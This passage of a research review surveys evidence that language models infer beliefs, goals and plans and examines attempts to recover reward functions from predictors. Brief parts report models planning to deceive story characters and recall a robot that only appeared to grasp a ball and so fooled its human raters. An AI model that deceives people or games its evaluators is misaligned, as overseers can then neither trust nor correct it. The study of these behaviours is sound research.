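Suppose Noor pours from the pitcher 95% of the time if she thinks it contains oat milk and 5% of the time if she thinks it contains almond milk. An observer who is 90% sure that she missed the swap should expect her to pour with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. If she does pour, the observer should then be over 99% sure that she missed it. But if Noor didn't care about orders, she would pour either way, and the observer would learn nothing about her belief from seeing her pour.

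In 2024, most models were much worse at predicting actions than at inferring beliefs. The table shows the percentage of stories for which a model answered correctly both when the protagonist saw the change and when she missed it, based on results that Zhu and colleagues compiled. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Belief, from what she saw | Action, from what she saw | Belief, from her action |
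|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 | 79 | 40 |
| Claude | 81 | 27 | 33 |
| Claude 2 | 68 | 34 | 39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 17 | 18 |
| LLaMA-65B | 51 | 45 | 40 |

Claude identified 82% of false beliefs but predicted only 28% of the actions that followed from them. When the protagonist knew about the change, it predicted 98% of her actions. We would expect this pattern from a model that ignores the protagonist's belief and picks whichever action would actually satisfy her desire, because she takes that action when her belief is true but not when it is false. LLaMA-65B, the only base model here, had a much smaller gap, but one base model isn't enough to tell whether post-training caused the difference.

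Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the tasks share a representation. They used belief questions to find a direction for false belief, then steered two small post-trained models along it while the models answered action questions. The share of stories with both actions right rose from 26% to 33% for Mistral-7B and from 31% to 37% for DeepSeek-7B. Random directions produced no improvement. Accuracy on true beliefs fell by only two percentage points, so the steering did more than make the models treat every character as mistaken. Changing the represented belief therefore affects the predicted action, but only slightly.

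The gap in the table has largely closed for the best models. Van Duijn and colleagues report that these now match people on many such tests. Recent models can also choose actions for their effect on beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), a model tries to give characters particular beliefs by directing them to different rooms, so that they witness some events and miss others. State-of-the-art models could plan such moves, and succeeded more often when the task didn't require deception. Deception takes a longer plan because the model typically has to arrange for a character to see one thing and then miss a change to it.

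### Inferring an opponent's strategy

Stories usually state what a character saw and wanted, but a player in a game has to work out the opponent's hidden properties from past moves. Sobotka and colleagues had three post-trained models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) play several such games. In the main game, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model doesn't know.

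Linear probes on the activations just before a model chose its move could estimate the opponent's strategy, meaning how often the opponent plays each action. They could also predict the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, and identify which of two described types the opponent was more accurately than chance. The probes were usually more accurate than the models' answers to direct questions. A linear classifier given only the payoffs and past moves nearly matched the probe on the opponent's strategy, but did no better than chance on the opponent's type or the equilibrium, so the network must have done some computation to represent those two.

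In one version of the game, the two possible opponents have different payoff tables, which are the nearest thing in the experiment to goals rather than strategies. To identify the opponent, the model has to work out how a player with each table would behave and compare this with the record of play. When the prompt stated how each type plays, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when the types' strategies also depended on the colour of the round. Accuracy was no higher when the types differed only in their payoffs, and for some models it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A non-linear probe showed the same decline. So there is much less evidence that these models infer an opponent's goals than that they track its behaviour.

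The models also became worse at using evidence as games went on. In one prompt, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second type 63%. By Bayes' rule, each A should raise the log odds of the second type by ln(0.63/0.28) = 0.81. The beliefs decoded from Llama changed by about the right amount in early rounds but too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the decoded and ideal changes had fallen below half its initial value. Moves from the middle of a game were also harder to decode than the first and most recent ones.

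The weakest link was between belief and action. Sobotka and colleagues calculated how many points a player would earn by choosing the best reply to the opponent's strategy as decoded by the probe. Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random play, and replying to its decoded belief would have gained 96.2% of the remainder. They also report that such replies would have improved the models' payoffs in about 95% of games. This figure overstates the problem because they compared the replies with the model's full probabilities, so a model that gave the better action 99% probability would still count as losing something. But their conclusion held when they used only the model's most probable action.

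Part of the loss came from a preference for the letter A. When A was the best reply, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it gave B a much lower probability when B was best. The preference for A remained when the researchers listed B first. Steering the models towards a different belief about the opponent's strategy moved their play in the expected direction in only around 70% of trials, where chance is 50%.

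In the version with two payoff tables, Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time, although the probes identified the opponent's type least well there. Llama may be able to play well without working out the type. However, the sample prompt describes a zero-sum game in which A and B earn the same on average against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, so some of the 94% may come from ties.

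Newer models act more consistently with their stated beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained by acting on its stated belief in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

The failures at this last link are less relevant to predictors than the decoding results are, because the models were choosing their own moves. Sobotka and colleagues found similar patterns in the base versions of two smaller Qwen3 models, but they checked only how those models form beliefs. It would be more informative to ask a base model to predict the opponent's next move, then edit the decoded type and see whether the prediction changes.

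### Desires in negotiations

Negotiators want different things and reveal only part of what they want, so negotiations are a natural place to look for represented desires. In *Beyond Words*, Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to read negotiators' mental states from the activations of three LLaMA-3 models, using conversations in which two people divide food, water and firewood for a camping trip.

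Linear probes mostly failed. On the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, they were exactly right at most 18% of the time for one negotiator, 28% for the other and 4% for both together. If the label is a full ranking of the three items, guessing would score 17% for each negotiator and 3% for both. A second method trains another language model as a decoder to answer questions about a negotiator, given the activations from the whole conversation. Its best scores were much higher, at 63%, 70% and 46%.

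This decoder is an extremely flexible probe, so it may have inferred the desires itself. At layer 5, it already scored 63% for one negotiator, about the same as in the middle of the network. But its score for both negotiators rose from 31% to 46% between those layers, so the model's own processing probably contributed something. In another dataset, the $R^2$ for predicting the prices that buyers and sellers offered reached 0.98, but people tend to type their offers into the chat.

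Jafari and colleagues then edited the activations to strengthen a speaker's beliefs, desires or intentions. The edited versions of the two larger models gave the better response in 63% and 67% of comparisons with the unedited versions. The edits clearly affected the text, but a response can be better without following from a particular desire.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) uses short stories that isolate desires more cleanly. In one, a coach books a soccer field and tells the team that they will be outside unless lightning forces them into the gym. The question is whether the coach wanted to practise indoors or outdoors. Another set of questions controls for beliefs by using objects with outdated information, such as an old bus schedule. Researchers could extend these stories to actions by making both places unavailable. They could then patch in activations from a version where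 the coach prefers the gym, and check whether the model now predicts that the coach will call another gym instead of another field.

### Naming hidden goals from a plan

Inferring goals from a finished plan is the reverse of predicting a plan from goals. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested this in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, using puzzles about tasks such as stacking blocks and operating satellites. They examined only the models' answers, so their evidence is behavioural.

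In each puzzle, a simulated person has several goals and some mistaken beliefs about the starting position. A planning program finds the shortest plan that would achieve the goals if those beliefs were true. The model receives the plan, the true starting position, the starting position the person believes in, and some of the goals, and has to name the hidden ones. For example, the input might include the person's goal of having block 5 on block 1, but not their goals of having block 3 on block 4 and ending up holding block 2. The table gives the percentage of hidden goals that two models found, and the percentage of puzzles in which they named all the hidden goals and no false ones.

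| Type of puzzle | Gemma-4-26B, goals found | Gemma-4-26B, puzzles solved | Qwen3.5-27B, goals found | Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 33 | 18 | 44 | 27 |
| Making snacks | 49 | 24 | 52 | 25 |
| Deliveries | 37 | 32 | 66 | 45 |
| Planetary rovers | 48 | 29 | 75 | 56 |
| Satellites | 30 | 8 | 55 | 15 |

The models often recovered some of the goals but seldom all of them. Goals are hard to infer from a plan because the plan also achieves many things besides what the person wants. Moving a block onto the table may be a goal or just a way to reach the block underneath. A shortest plan has no wasted steps, which narrows the possible goals, but Qwen still added false goals to a quarter of its answers about blocks.

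Sikes and Sreedharan generated the goals at random, so the models could not rely on knowing what people usually want. This makes the puzzles a good test of inference from a plan, but the results probably understate how well the same models would guess the goals of real people, who mostly want familiar things. When the models could ask questions first, their answers improved greatly in some types of puzzle, but the replies came from another language model that had the full list of goals.

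### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model may also represent a plan for the text it is about to write. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the model's second line ended with "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed features associated with "rabbit", the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead.

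The model could have improvised, writing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* defines planning as an internal representation of a future word that is active early and influences all the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into forward planning, where the model stores the rhyme at the end of the first line, and backward planning, where it fits the middle of the second line to that rhyme. It reports evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and steering altered both forward and backward planning.

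*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only forward planning in the Qwen3 family. Steering the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters towards a new rhyme changed the final word. The researchers then removed that word and had the model finish the same line without steering. If the steered model had written the middle of the line to suit the new rhyme, the unsteered model should have tended to use that rhyme too, but it returned to the original nearly 60% of the time. This is a hard test because the first line was still there and favoured the original rhyme. Even so, the words in between evidently did little to rule it out.

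*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It counts a position in the text as causally active only if patching in that position's activations from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards the other rhyme.

### A language model in a grid

Researchers have returned to grids to study longer plans. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The prompt contains the whole grid and an instruction to reach a marked square, so the model doesn't have to infer the goal. It writes out its reasoning and then makes one move at a time.

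A probe with a hidden layer was up to 75.7% accurate at predicting what each square contained, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of the same size. The hidden-layer probe located the goal only roughly, but its best guess was on average less than two squares away, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the probe's overall accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%.

Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on the grid they had decoded from it. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. They take this to suggest that many of the model's errors came from an imprecise map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. But two of the four directions often lead towards a goal, so a wrong move will often be right on an inaccurate grid by chance. Overall, the true grid explained the model's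 moves slightly better, since about 87% were optimal on it, compared with 82.5% on the decoded grid.

Another decoder predicted the next ten moves together. Its best version identified the next move 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. The earlier activations were better for predicting the first five moves, but the decoder got all five right only 7.3% of the time. Choosing randomly among four directions would succeed about 0.1% of the time. The evidence for a detailed plan is still modest, because information that the goal lay up and to the right would be enough to raise this to about 3%, by guessing between those two directions at each step.

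The causal evidence is weaker still. Patching changed the model's moves only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the squares of the grid or just before the answer. Replacing all the activations at the squares is close to giving the model a different grid.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, examined the same model in a grid where it must fetch a key to open a door. They estimated how much it valued each position, $g(s)$, from the moves it made, and used probes to estimate its belief $q(s)$ about where it was and whether it had the key. If $T(s,a)$ is the position that move $a$ leads to, the gap between belief and action is

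$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

This gap is the value that the model loses by making move $a$ instead of the best move given its decoded belief. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the decoded belief became less precise. But the estimated values were poor. On positions held out from the fitting, they predicted the model's moves 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. The gap before reasoning is therefore weak evidence of whether the model was acting against its own preferences.

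The written reasoning had a much clearer effect. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its choice typically settled about halfway through the reasoning, long before the text stated a decision. When they combined one grid with reasoning from a different situation, the model gave the move that fitted the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made in that grid only 0.13 to 0.17. Steering its activations towards a chosen move worked 3.6% of the time, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Much of this model's plan may be in the text it has written.

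### The model's own plan or an author's

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS-20B are both post-trained, so it is hard to tell whether their plans are their own or those of an agent they are simulating. The grid network of Kobayashi and colleagues had only learned to predict recorded walkers, so the subgoals that the probes detected belonged to the walkers. A rhyme in Haiku could belong to a poet whom the model is simulating. Human poets often choose a rhyme first and write towards it, so representing the likely rhyme before the second line begins would help a pure predictor of poems. But choosing a rhyme early would also help a system with its own aim of completing the couplet, and suppressing "rabbit" would change the line in either case. The rhyme could also belong to both the poet and the model, if the model writes by predicting a poet and uses a single variable for the word that the poet intends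 and the word that the model will produce.

GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour in the grid is just as ambiguous. Its instructions give it a goal, and its post-training rewarded it for completing tasks, so the plan may be its own. However, in grids with a useless key, Arghal and colleagues found that it picked up the key in 17% of attempts and that 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A predictor of typical players would make this mistake because players usually need the keys they find, but so would an agent that had come to value keys during training.

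To separate these explanations, researchers need a case where the model and the agent it predicts have different goals. They could give GPT-OSS-20B a record of a walker who has headed for red in several layouts, and instruct the model itself to reach blue. They would then present a new layout and ask the model to predict the walker's next move in some runs and to make its own move in others, starting from the same square each time. They could then patch in activations from runs where the walker prefers blue, and separately from runs where the model is instructed to reach red.

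If changing the walker's goal affected only the predicted move, and changing the instructed goal affected only the model's own move, the model would represent the two goals separately. If one feature controlled both moves, the model would be using it for both its own goals and other agents' goals, and would have to record separately whose goal it was. A similar test for rhymes could use a poet who always ends lines with an abstract noun. Researchers would compare Haiku's features at the end of the first line when it predicts this poet's next line and when it writes its own.

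A goal that affects only the model's own moves might still belong to a character the model is playing, such as the Assistant. Researchers could repeat the experiment while the model plays people with different aims, including one who has no interest in keys. If the attraction to keys disappeared, it would probably belong to the character. If it persisted whoever the model was playing, that would be better evidence that the model has a goal of its own, though the attraction might also be a habit that serves no goal.

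## Whether a reward function can be recovered from a predictor

Researchers programmed the walkers in the grid experiments, so they knew every goal in advance. Nobody has a complete list of people's goals, so anyone who wants to use a predictor to find out what people want needs a way to turn its predictions or activations into a score for outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and involves searching for behaviour that earns high reward.

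Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that every model trained to predict the next token contains a reward function, which they call the endogenous reward, and that one can calculate it from the model's outputs without further training. The calculation is valid, but the reward it produces mostly measures how probable an answer is.

### From predictions to rewards

The derivation starts with an agent that favours better actions without always taking the best one. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, including a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The agent acts with probabilities

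$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big), \qquad V(s) = \ln \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')$$

$V(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and is also the value of being in state $s$. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state $s'$ it leads to, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. Rearranging this gives the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

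For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and $s'$ is the text with that token added. The model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The agent's formula is the same, with $Q$ in place of the logits. So we can treat the logits as $Q$, calculate $V(s')$ from the logits one token later, and subtract it from the added token's logit to get a reward.

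Li, Xu and colleagues prove that the logits are a solution to an established form of inverse reinforcement learning. The proof is short because that method, applied to text, maximises the probability of the recorded tokens, as next-token training does. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a similar equivalence for supervised fine-tuning (next-token training on example answers) when there is no discounting.

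Interpreting the result as an author's reward requires assuming that the author chose every token by the softmax rule above, in pursuit of one fixed reward, and that the model has learned the author's probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues show that under these assumptions the model's preferences between answers are close to the author's. At a softmax temperature of 1, the model's probability of preferring one answer to another differs from the author's by at most $H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the length of the answers in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any log-probability. For answers of 200 tokens and a largest error of only 0.01, this limit is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

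The derivation also works when no agent produced the data. Suppose a model learns to predict tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If its logits are the log-probabilities, then $V$ is zero everywhere, and the reward is −0.36 for heads and −1.20 for tails. Read as a goal, this reward would mean that the coin prefers heads. Any predictor with a softmax output contains a reward function in this sense, whether or not it represents anyone's goals. *LC-ERD* (2026) uses the same derivation to conclude that pretraining constructs a reward that captures the logical consistency of the data, but the derivation would be just as valid for illogical data.

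### The score for a whole answer

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A model could add any number $c(s)$ to all its logits in state $s$ and still make exactly the same predictions. This would raise $V(s)$ by $c(s)$, so the reward would change by

$$c(s) - \gamma\, c(s')$$

The training loss is the same for every choice of $c$, so the reward for a single token is partly arbitrary.

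Most of this arbitrariness disappears when there is no discounting and one adds up the rewards for a whole answer. Each token's reward is then its log-probability plus $V(s) - V(s')$. The value after one token cancels against the value before the next, leaving

$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = \ln \pi(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) + V(\text{prompt}) - V(\text{end})$$

Li, Xu and colleagues set the value at the end of an answer to zero, and the prompt's value is the same for every answer to that prompt. The endogenous reward therefore ranks those answers by their probability.

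For example, suppose a quiz site asks for the capital of Australia. Everyone who answers wants to be right, but 60% write "Sydney" and 35% write "Canberra" (the numbers are made up). The reward recovered from a perfect predictor of these answers is ln 0.60 = −0.51 for "Sydney" and ln 0.35 = −1.05 for "Canberra". The wrong answer gets the higher reward because the softmax rule, though it allows for mistakes, assumes that agents make worse choices less often than better ones. If 1% write "Canberra, though many people say Sydney", this more helpful answer gets a reward of only ln 0.01 = −4.61.

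Authors who want different things pose another problem, because a predictor's output averages over their possible goals. When the walker has red to its left and blue to its right and has not yet moved, the probability that it will go right twice is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. Going left twice is equally probable, and each path with one step in each direction has a probability of 0.16. The recovered reward is the same for red and blue but is higher for taking two steps in the same direction, a preference that no walker has. The predictor's activations might still contain an accurate estimate of the walker's goal, but treating the averaged output as the behaviour of a single agent can't recover it.

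### Results with language models

Li, Xu and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. They calculated the reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared it with reward models trained on human preferences. They also compared it with a generative verifier, which scores an answer by the probability that the same Qwen model assigns to "yes" when asked whether the answer is good. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 50%.

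| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 86.9 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Best trained reward model (Skywork) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B reward model | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| Generative verifier | 70.7 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 64.6 |

Matching the best trained model's average is impressive for a method that needs no preference data. However, the developers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already taught it which answers people prefer during post-training, so the result can't show that prediction alone would have produced such a reward.

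On the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, the endogenous reward did no better than guessing. The same model, Qwen, scored 57.8% when asked directly, so it had some information about which answer was better that the probability of the answer did not reflect.

The experiments also used a different formula from the one in the theory. Li, Xu and colleagues gave later tokens less weight, reasoning that earlier tokens influence what follows. On RM-Bench, each token counted for 93% as much as the one before it, down to a minimum of 3% of the first token's weight, reached after about 50 tokens. This weighting makes the score depend heavily on how an answer begins. It also stops the $V$ terms from cancelling, so the score depends on the constants $c(s)$ that training leaves undetermined.

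In another test, the researchers gave Qwen a prompt describing the preferences of one of four fields: academia, business, literature and art, or entertainment. Each version of the reward was most accurate on its own field, at 63 to 77%. With the entertainment prompt, accuracy was 72% on entertainment and 30% on academic answers. We would expect this if the score measures what a certain kind of writer would probably write. It also suggests that specifying the author closely enough that only one goal remains likely could partly solve the problem of averaged goals.

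Li, Xu and colleagues used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B further, which raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 33.0 to 38.8. Rewarding a model for answers to which it already assigns high probability makes it give its most typical answers more often. This can help because the most typical answer is often the best one, as is the most popular move among weak chess players. In the researchers' sample problem, the original model started writing Python code and failed, while the trained version gave a short, clear solution. The researchers report no comparison with an arbitrary reward, so some of the gain may have come from tidier answers. They also warn that a model trained this way could amplify its own biases by rewarding itself for false or harmful text that fits the patterns it has learned.

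Adding up log-probabilities has another drawback, which is that no token can score above zero, so longer answers tend to score lower. Li, Vu and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probabilities from an earlier point in the same fine-tuning:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \ln \pi_{\text{final}}(a \mid s) - \ln \pi_{\text{halfway}}(a \mid s)$$

The researchers illustrate this with a question about Eliza, who earns 10 dollars an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. When they changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a solution, the wrong digit "2" received a low reward. Four base models that were fine-tuned on 100,000 example answers and then trained with this reward did better than with fine-tuning alone. But the wrong digit is both a mistake and improbable, so the example can't distinguish between a reward for correctness and one for typicality. Some of the example answers also came from other language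 models, so it is unclear whose aims the reward would represent.

### When probabilities make poor rewards

A similar difference of log-probabilities appears in models trained on human preferences. The reward is $\beta \ln(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. Researchers call a model used this way an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model starts from the same network but calculates the reward as a weighted sum of its activations. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds on the same preference pairs, using six post-trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

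The implicit models did worse than the explicit ones on ordinary test pairs, and also when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. They did comparably or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues found that the implicit models did worse because they rely on the particular tokens in an answer. Training an implicit model to give one answer a higher reward may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it, because the paraphrase has different tokens. An explicit model is more likely to treat the two answers alike, because they produce similar activations.

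The researchers also tested a popular alternative explanation, that an implicit model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit one 98.0%, even though the implicit model could not produce a single correct route.

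These models learned from labelled preferences, so they are not pure predictors. But if base models have the same weakness, their activations would be a better place to look for what an author wants than the probabilities they give to particular words. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also cautions that changing even one token creates a state the model has probably never encountered, so the reward can vary a lot between answers that mean the same thing.

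### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour leaves its reward undetermined, as Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a walker wants to reach blue, and someone also pays it a dollar for every step towards blue and charges it a dollar for every step away. On any detour that returns to the same cell, the payments cancel, so the best route is unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, call this reward shaping. They proved that one can add

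$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for any function $\Phi$ of the state without changing the best behaviour. The arbitrary constants in the logits have the same effect, with $\Phi = -c$. According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, multiplying by a positive number is also safe, but any further change might alter the best behaviour unless one knows more about the environment.

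*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that one reward that fits an agent's behaviour is the logarithm of the agent's own action probabilities. An agent with this reward values doing what it already tends to do. A reward for stepping right and a reward for reaching blue can also explain the same walks, but they lead to different walks once the colours change places. The choice between rewards therefore matters most when someone wants to use the reward in a new situation, which is usually why people want one.

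More varied observations can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that the reward of agents that follow the softmax rule can be recovered up to a constant by observing how they act on the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that when several agents share a reward but act in different environments, those environments must differ enough that only a constant shaping term fits all of them.

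This is hard to apply to text one token at a time, because adding a token has the same result for every writer. Results do vary in the world that writers describe, so a researcher could treat their behaviour as events in that world, such as asking for a refund or recommending a friend for a job, and compare people in different circumstances. The researcher would have to assume that the same reward applies throughout. The comparison also wouldn't help with the quiz, where people try to answer correctly and reliably fail.

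### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine the case where the agent's rationality is also unknown. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. An observer who knows the behaviour $\pi$ has to find a pair for which $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward at all will fit, if one chooses the planner to match. Some of the pairs are absurd:

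| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Acts as the person does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

If we replace a person's reward with its exact opposite, and their planner with one that pursues the opposite of any reward it is given, the predicted behaviour stays the same. Observing the person in more environments doesn't show which pair of reward and planner is correct, because these pairs make the same predictions in every environment.

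Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the absurd pairs, which are among the simplest because a few lines of code can construct them from the behaviour. A realistic pair has to include much more detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify how strong this bias is in each case. The proof that the absurd pairs are simple depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that realistic pairs are more complicated is a conjecture, but the absurd pairs exist whichever language is used and whether or not the conjecture is true.

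Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar point with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. An ideal predictor would amount to such a table, yet Christiano considers the problem wide open. Improving the predictor only makes it better at imitating people. Doing better than people by their own standards requires knowing which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, and accurate prediction can't determine this. He accepts that simple models of error work well enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would for designing a city.

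Assumptions about rationality can narrow the possibilities. If we assume that the people taking the quiz want to be right and write what they believe, "Sydney" is evidence of a false belief rather than a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann mention research on inferring preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. They call such assumptions normative because observation alone can't establish them. People often readily agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions.

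A few labels could also help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies how different kinds of data can each remove some of the ambiguity. If a walker truthfully tells us that it wants blue, we can rule out the opposite reward. With people, we have to decide how far to trust what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change people's answers about their own values.

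The theorem assumes that the observer has only behaviour to go on, so a predictor's activations might provide further evidence. The theorem also concerns a single person. A model that predicts millions of people can save space by learning one general method of planning and a separate goal for each person, as ToMnet did for its agents. Rewarding "whatever the person does" would then be a poor choice, because the model would have to store each person's whole behaviour separately. This gives some reason to hope that a predictor would divide behaviour into goals, beliefs and abilities roughly as we do.

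But this argument doesn't rule out the opposite reward, because a shared planner that pursues the opposite of every goal is just as compact. Labels could probably settle which reward is correct. If nearly everyone has the same bias, a predictor can also predict their behaviour without representing whether the bias is a mistake or a preference, and settling that requires a judgement about what counts as a mistake.

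### Whose value a value signal measures

Some researchers have found quantities resembling rewards directly in the activations of language models. *Temporal-difference learning* is a method in which an agent estimates the value of each state and corrects the estimate as it goes. The correction depends on the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

which is positive when things turn out better than expected. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) examined models doing three tasks, including a grid world and a game with two decisions per round. The researchers fitted sparse autoencoders and compared the resulting features with errors calculated by standard reinforcement learning agents. Some features matched the errors. In the tasks with rewards, the prompt supplied the reward and the model had to learn which choices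 earned it. The features therefore concern the value of choices in that task, and the model didn't have to infer what anybody wanted.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a model's estimate of its own success by training a small non-linear probe to predict whether the model would eventually answer a question correctly. The probe needed less than 1% of the entries in the model's activations, and the researchers call these entries value neurons. Another small set of entries predicts when a step of reasoning makes success more or less likely. They call these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells associated with surprise about rewards.

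Xu and colleagues tested whether the value neurons matter by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. Across four layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this lowered average accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 20.3%, while removing random entries lowered it only to 74.6%. In one of these layers, removing the top value neurons had little effect on two tests of factual recall. But the selected entries might carry something else that reasoning requires, and the researchers call the causal evidence preliminary. They say these entries may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, so removing them could be disruptive whatever they represent.

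The value in this study is the chance that the model itself will produce an answer that a grader marks correct. The Qwen model had also been trained with rewards for correct answers, so the signal may not have come from learning to predict text. Even in a base model, the signal could help predict text without measuring what the author wants, because a solution that is going well usually continues differently from one that is going badly.

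Researchers could separate these possibilities by having a base model continue the answers of a character who is deliberately failing a test, then checking the supposed value neurons when the character makes a convincing mistake. The neurons' value estimate should fall if they track correctness and rise if they track the character's success at getting what they want. In the second case, patching in activations from a story about an honest student should also make the model predict more correct answers.

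## Whether a model's knowledge of human goals can give an AI its values

Nobody has yet extracted a trustworthy reward function from a predictor, but developers may not need one. If pretraining already produces a model of what people want, it may be easier to get an AI to act on that knowledge directly than to write it down as a score.

### Alignment by default

John Wentworth made an early version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020), though he begins with a reason to doubt it. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, including whatever depends on their values, but nobody could point to the part of it that represents those values. So besides predicting accurately, the model has to represent values in some simple form that another system can use.

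Networks trained for prediction often have simple representations of complicated things. For example, a single neuron or direction often responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by appealing to "natural abstractions", which are summaries of the information about an object that matters far away from it. The position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to someone across the field, but its species and height might. A network uses less of its limited capacity if it keeps only the summary. Wentworth expects "human" to be such a summary, with values as one component, as a branching pattern is for a tree. He gave a probability of about 70% that predictive training gives networks a simple representation of human values. He later said that this figure was about the things people care about, and that he was less sure about values themselves.

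The second step is to train the model further on data about what people want. These data are always imperfect; human raters, for example, approved of the robot claw when it only seemed to grasp a ball. But a model that already represents what the raters want could score well by using that representation, without learning how the raters make mistakes.

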